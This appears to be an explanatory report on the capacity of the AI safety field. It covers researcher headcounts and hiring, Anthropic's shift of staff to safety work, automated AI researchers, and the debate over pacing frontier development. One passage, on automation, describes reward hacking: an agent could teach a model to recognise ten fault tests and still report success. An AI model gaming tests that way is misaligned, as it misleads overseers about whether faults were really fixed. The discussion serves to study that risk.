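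Security has a similar problem. Companies want people who can protect model weights, and O'Brien and colleagues' experts rated that work as highly important. But organisations devoted to AI security have only 21 FTEs, and few training programmes prepare people for the work. That count excludes the companies' own security departments, which are probably much larger.

Employers have also favoured certain types of researcher. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, based on 31 interviews, sorted researchers into "Connectors", who define new lines of research; "Iterators", who develop a line through experiments; and "Amplifiers", who manage and communicate. In 2024 large companies mainly wanted experienced Iterators who could work through a backlog of experiments. Organisations of 10 to 30 people also wanted Amplifiers. A field that hires mostly Iterators will make steady progress on known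 questions but have fewer people looking for the ones it has missed.

Pay pushes researchers in the same direction as supervision does. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, nearly all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees became millionaires when the company went public in November 2026. Few universities or charities can match that. A researcher who prefers to study how AI affects prisoners or schoolchildren may have to accept a far lower income and fewer possible employers. Rich former employees could also fund research, but neglected subjects would benefit only if those funders chose to support them.

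### Anthropic moves its own staff

A company with thousands of employees can increase its safety staff faster than any fellowship can. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying its next model, it had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that they came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and that more than 100 others were following, including some senior technical team leaders.

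A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's staff but a sixth of McAleese's technical count. The listed organisations would add 127 people in a year at 21% growth, so one company's decision can change the size of the field about as much as a year of recruitment elsewhere.

Any new staff who have designed training tasks for reinforcement learning know where models find loopholes, and the senior leaders among the new staff could supervise others. But making models more capable is different from finding out whether they are safe. Until the new staff have learned safety research, they may take up more of the existing researchers' time than they save.

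Many of them may not do research. An engineer who moves a model's weights to a better protected computer reduces a danger without producing new knowledge. How long they stay also matters. If most of the pretraining specialists returned to their old team when pretraining starts in January, the company would have gained only a few months of help, which an annual headcount might not show. If the additional staff had to share the same amount of computing power, each person would have less of it.

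The transfer also takes people away from capability research, which could slow the next model slightly. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post counts the move among several sacrifices that make the announcement more than a delay. To judge how large this sacrifice is, outsiders would need to know how many people remain on capability work and whether Anthropic hires replacements. A company that moved 100 people to safety and then recruited 200 for their old teams would have added 100 people to each kind of work.

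### AI systems as research staff

Developers hope that AI systems will do much of the research. Coding agents already write and run experiments, which makes it easier for people with modest programming skills to do safety research. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, describes how this is beginning to reduce demand for Iterators. Yet MATS found that automation is raising the standard that human researchers have to meet. Both changes may occur if agents take over the simple experiments that beginners used to learn from. Organisations would then need fewer beginners, but would later have fewer experienced people to choose from.

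In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This is encouraging, but ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, by the method used earlier for clean test runs. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily remove it, and a repair that works in one test may not survive further training.

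The study compared automated researchers with 28 people, too few to represent the whole profession. The result of any such comparison also depends on the conditions. A person with a week and one computer can try a few ideas, while an AI system with enough computing power can try hundreds and keep the best. This may not matter to a company that wants ten known faults repaired. But a funder can't learn from such a result whether the automated researchers understand the faults better than people do, or would have noticed them without help.

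In July, Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents based on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result.

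Two rejections are weak evidence about research in general. Even if the authors would have accepted three-quarters of such results, they would have rejected the first two about 6% of the time. They also had their own ideas about how to answer the questions and may have been hard to satisfy. Still, they were well placed to notice a conclusion that didn't follow from the experiments. The agents evidently got far enough to produce results that could be rejected, so engineering wasn't what held them back.

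The two studies fit together if a clear target makes research easier to automate. Suppose an agent has to make a model refuse more harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. A program can score each attempt within minutes, so the agent can make a thousand attempts and build on the best. A company can also use the score as a reward to train the next agent. But no such score exists for whether a test measures the right danger. Experienced people have to read the work and judge it, which takes hours, and they may disagree.

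Nearly all the safety papers that Silva and Oduro examined use automated metrics, so AI systems may soon do much of the research the field now publishes. But working towards a score can lead to reward hacking. An agent told to remove ten faults from a model could instead teach it to recognise the ten tests for them, and the agent's report might still look like a success. People therefore have to withhold some tests from the agent and check the repaired model under new conditions.

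The work that AI systems can't do limits how much they speed up the whole. If they can do a share s of a project and do it k times as fast as people, the project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose AI systems can do half of a typical safety project ten times as fast. The project then takes 55% as long, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the AI systems did their half instantly, the project would only be twice as fast. If they could do 80% of a capability project ten times as fast, that project would be about 3.6 times as fast. These shares are invented, but a larger share for capability research is plausible because it has many clear scores, such as perplexity and the number of programming tasks solved. AI help could therefore widen the gap between the two kinds of research while making both faster.

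METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, reported by WPXI, covers only well-specified tasks, where automation should work best. No comparable estimate exists for safety research. A company could produce one by recording how long its safety projects took with and without AI help, and how many results its senior researchers accepted.

The field could next run short of people to check results. If an experienced researcher needs four hours to check a result, one person can check about ten a week. Checking 1,000 results a week from AI agents would take 100 experienced researchers, and the field already has too few. Using other AI systems as checkers would help only if people could trust them, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't fully trust GPT-5.6 Sol.

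### How much time the work needs

More researchers and better tools increase how much safety work gets done each month, while slowing AI development gives that work more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" for alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

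In his November essay, Amodei writes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small." For him, those choices include training models carefully, looking inside them to see what they are doing, using well-tested safeguards, and being willing to hold a model back. He also expects today's systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

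The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks this is far too hopeful. Lifland (2026) wrote in the group's reply a day later, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, even with help from AI. It calls the companies' plans for using that help nebulous.

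The two positions are a little closer than they sound, because even a greatly reduced risk can be large. If slowing down for two years cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 5%, they could both be right, Amodei that the delay had greatly reduced the risk and Lifland that 5% was still far from very small. They disagree more deeply about what kind of problem alignment is. If companies already have most of the right methods and apply them carelessly, better organisation and a moderate delay could be enough. But if the methods for superintelligent systems don't exist yet, careful work with the present ones may only make a company overconfident.

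Mowshowitz calls the first view a theory of "operational excellence" and says that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from economic and social effects. That record supports Amodei's view, but it comes from models that people can still mostly understand and correct, so it is weaker evidence about systems that are more capable than the people who oversee them.

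Lifland also used a model of AI progress to estimate how much extra time Amodei's measures would provide. One milestone is an AI system that can fully automate AI research, and a later one is a system that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
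| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposed law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. The values for the longer wait also assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay the later milestone by 37 days, which is of the same order. The six-week delay of pretraining has a much smaller effect. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

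On these estimates, even the 60- to 90-day wait would provide less than half of the first extra year that Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from his other proposals, especially the power to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project supports letting governments block models, but expects disputes over each decision because the science of risk assessment is so immature. It would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials can measure without first settling whether a model is safe.

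Extra time is worth more if the field grows during it. At 21% annual growth, the field would have about 46% more researchers after a two-year delay, and some of the beginners could supervise others by then. Studies that can't be hurried, such as trials that follow people for a year, would have time to finish. Nobody has shown how many years of such work would make a superintelligent system safe. Neither Amodei's "year or two" nor Lifland's "many years" comes from a measured rate of progress on alignment.

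Competition between countries also complicates both views. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or two would use up that lead unless China also slowed or fell further behind. Amodei wants export controls on chips to hold China back while the United States seeks an agreement on safety. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the AI Futures Project would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.
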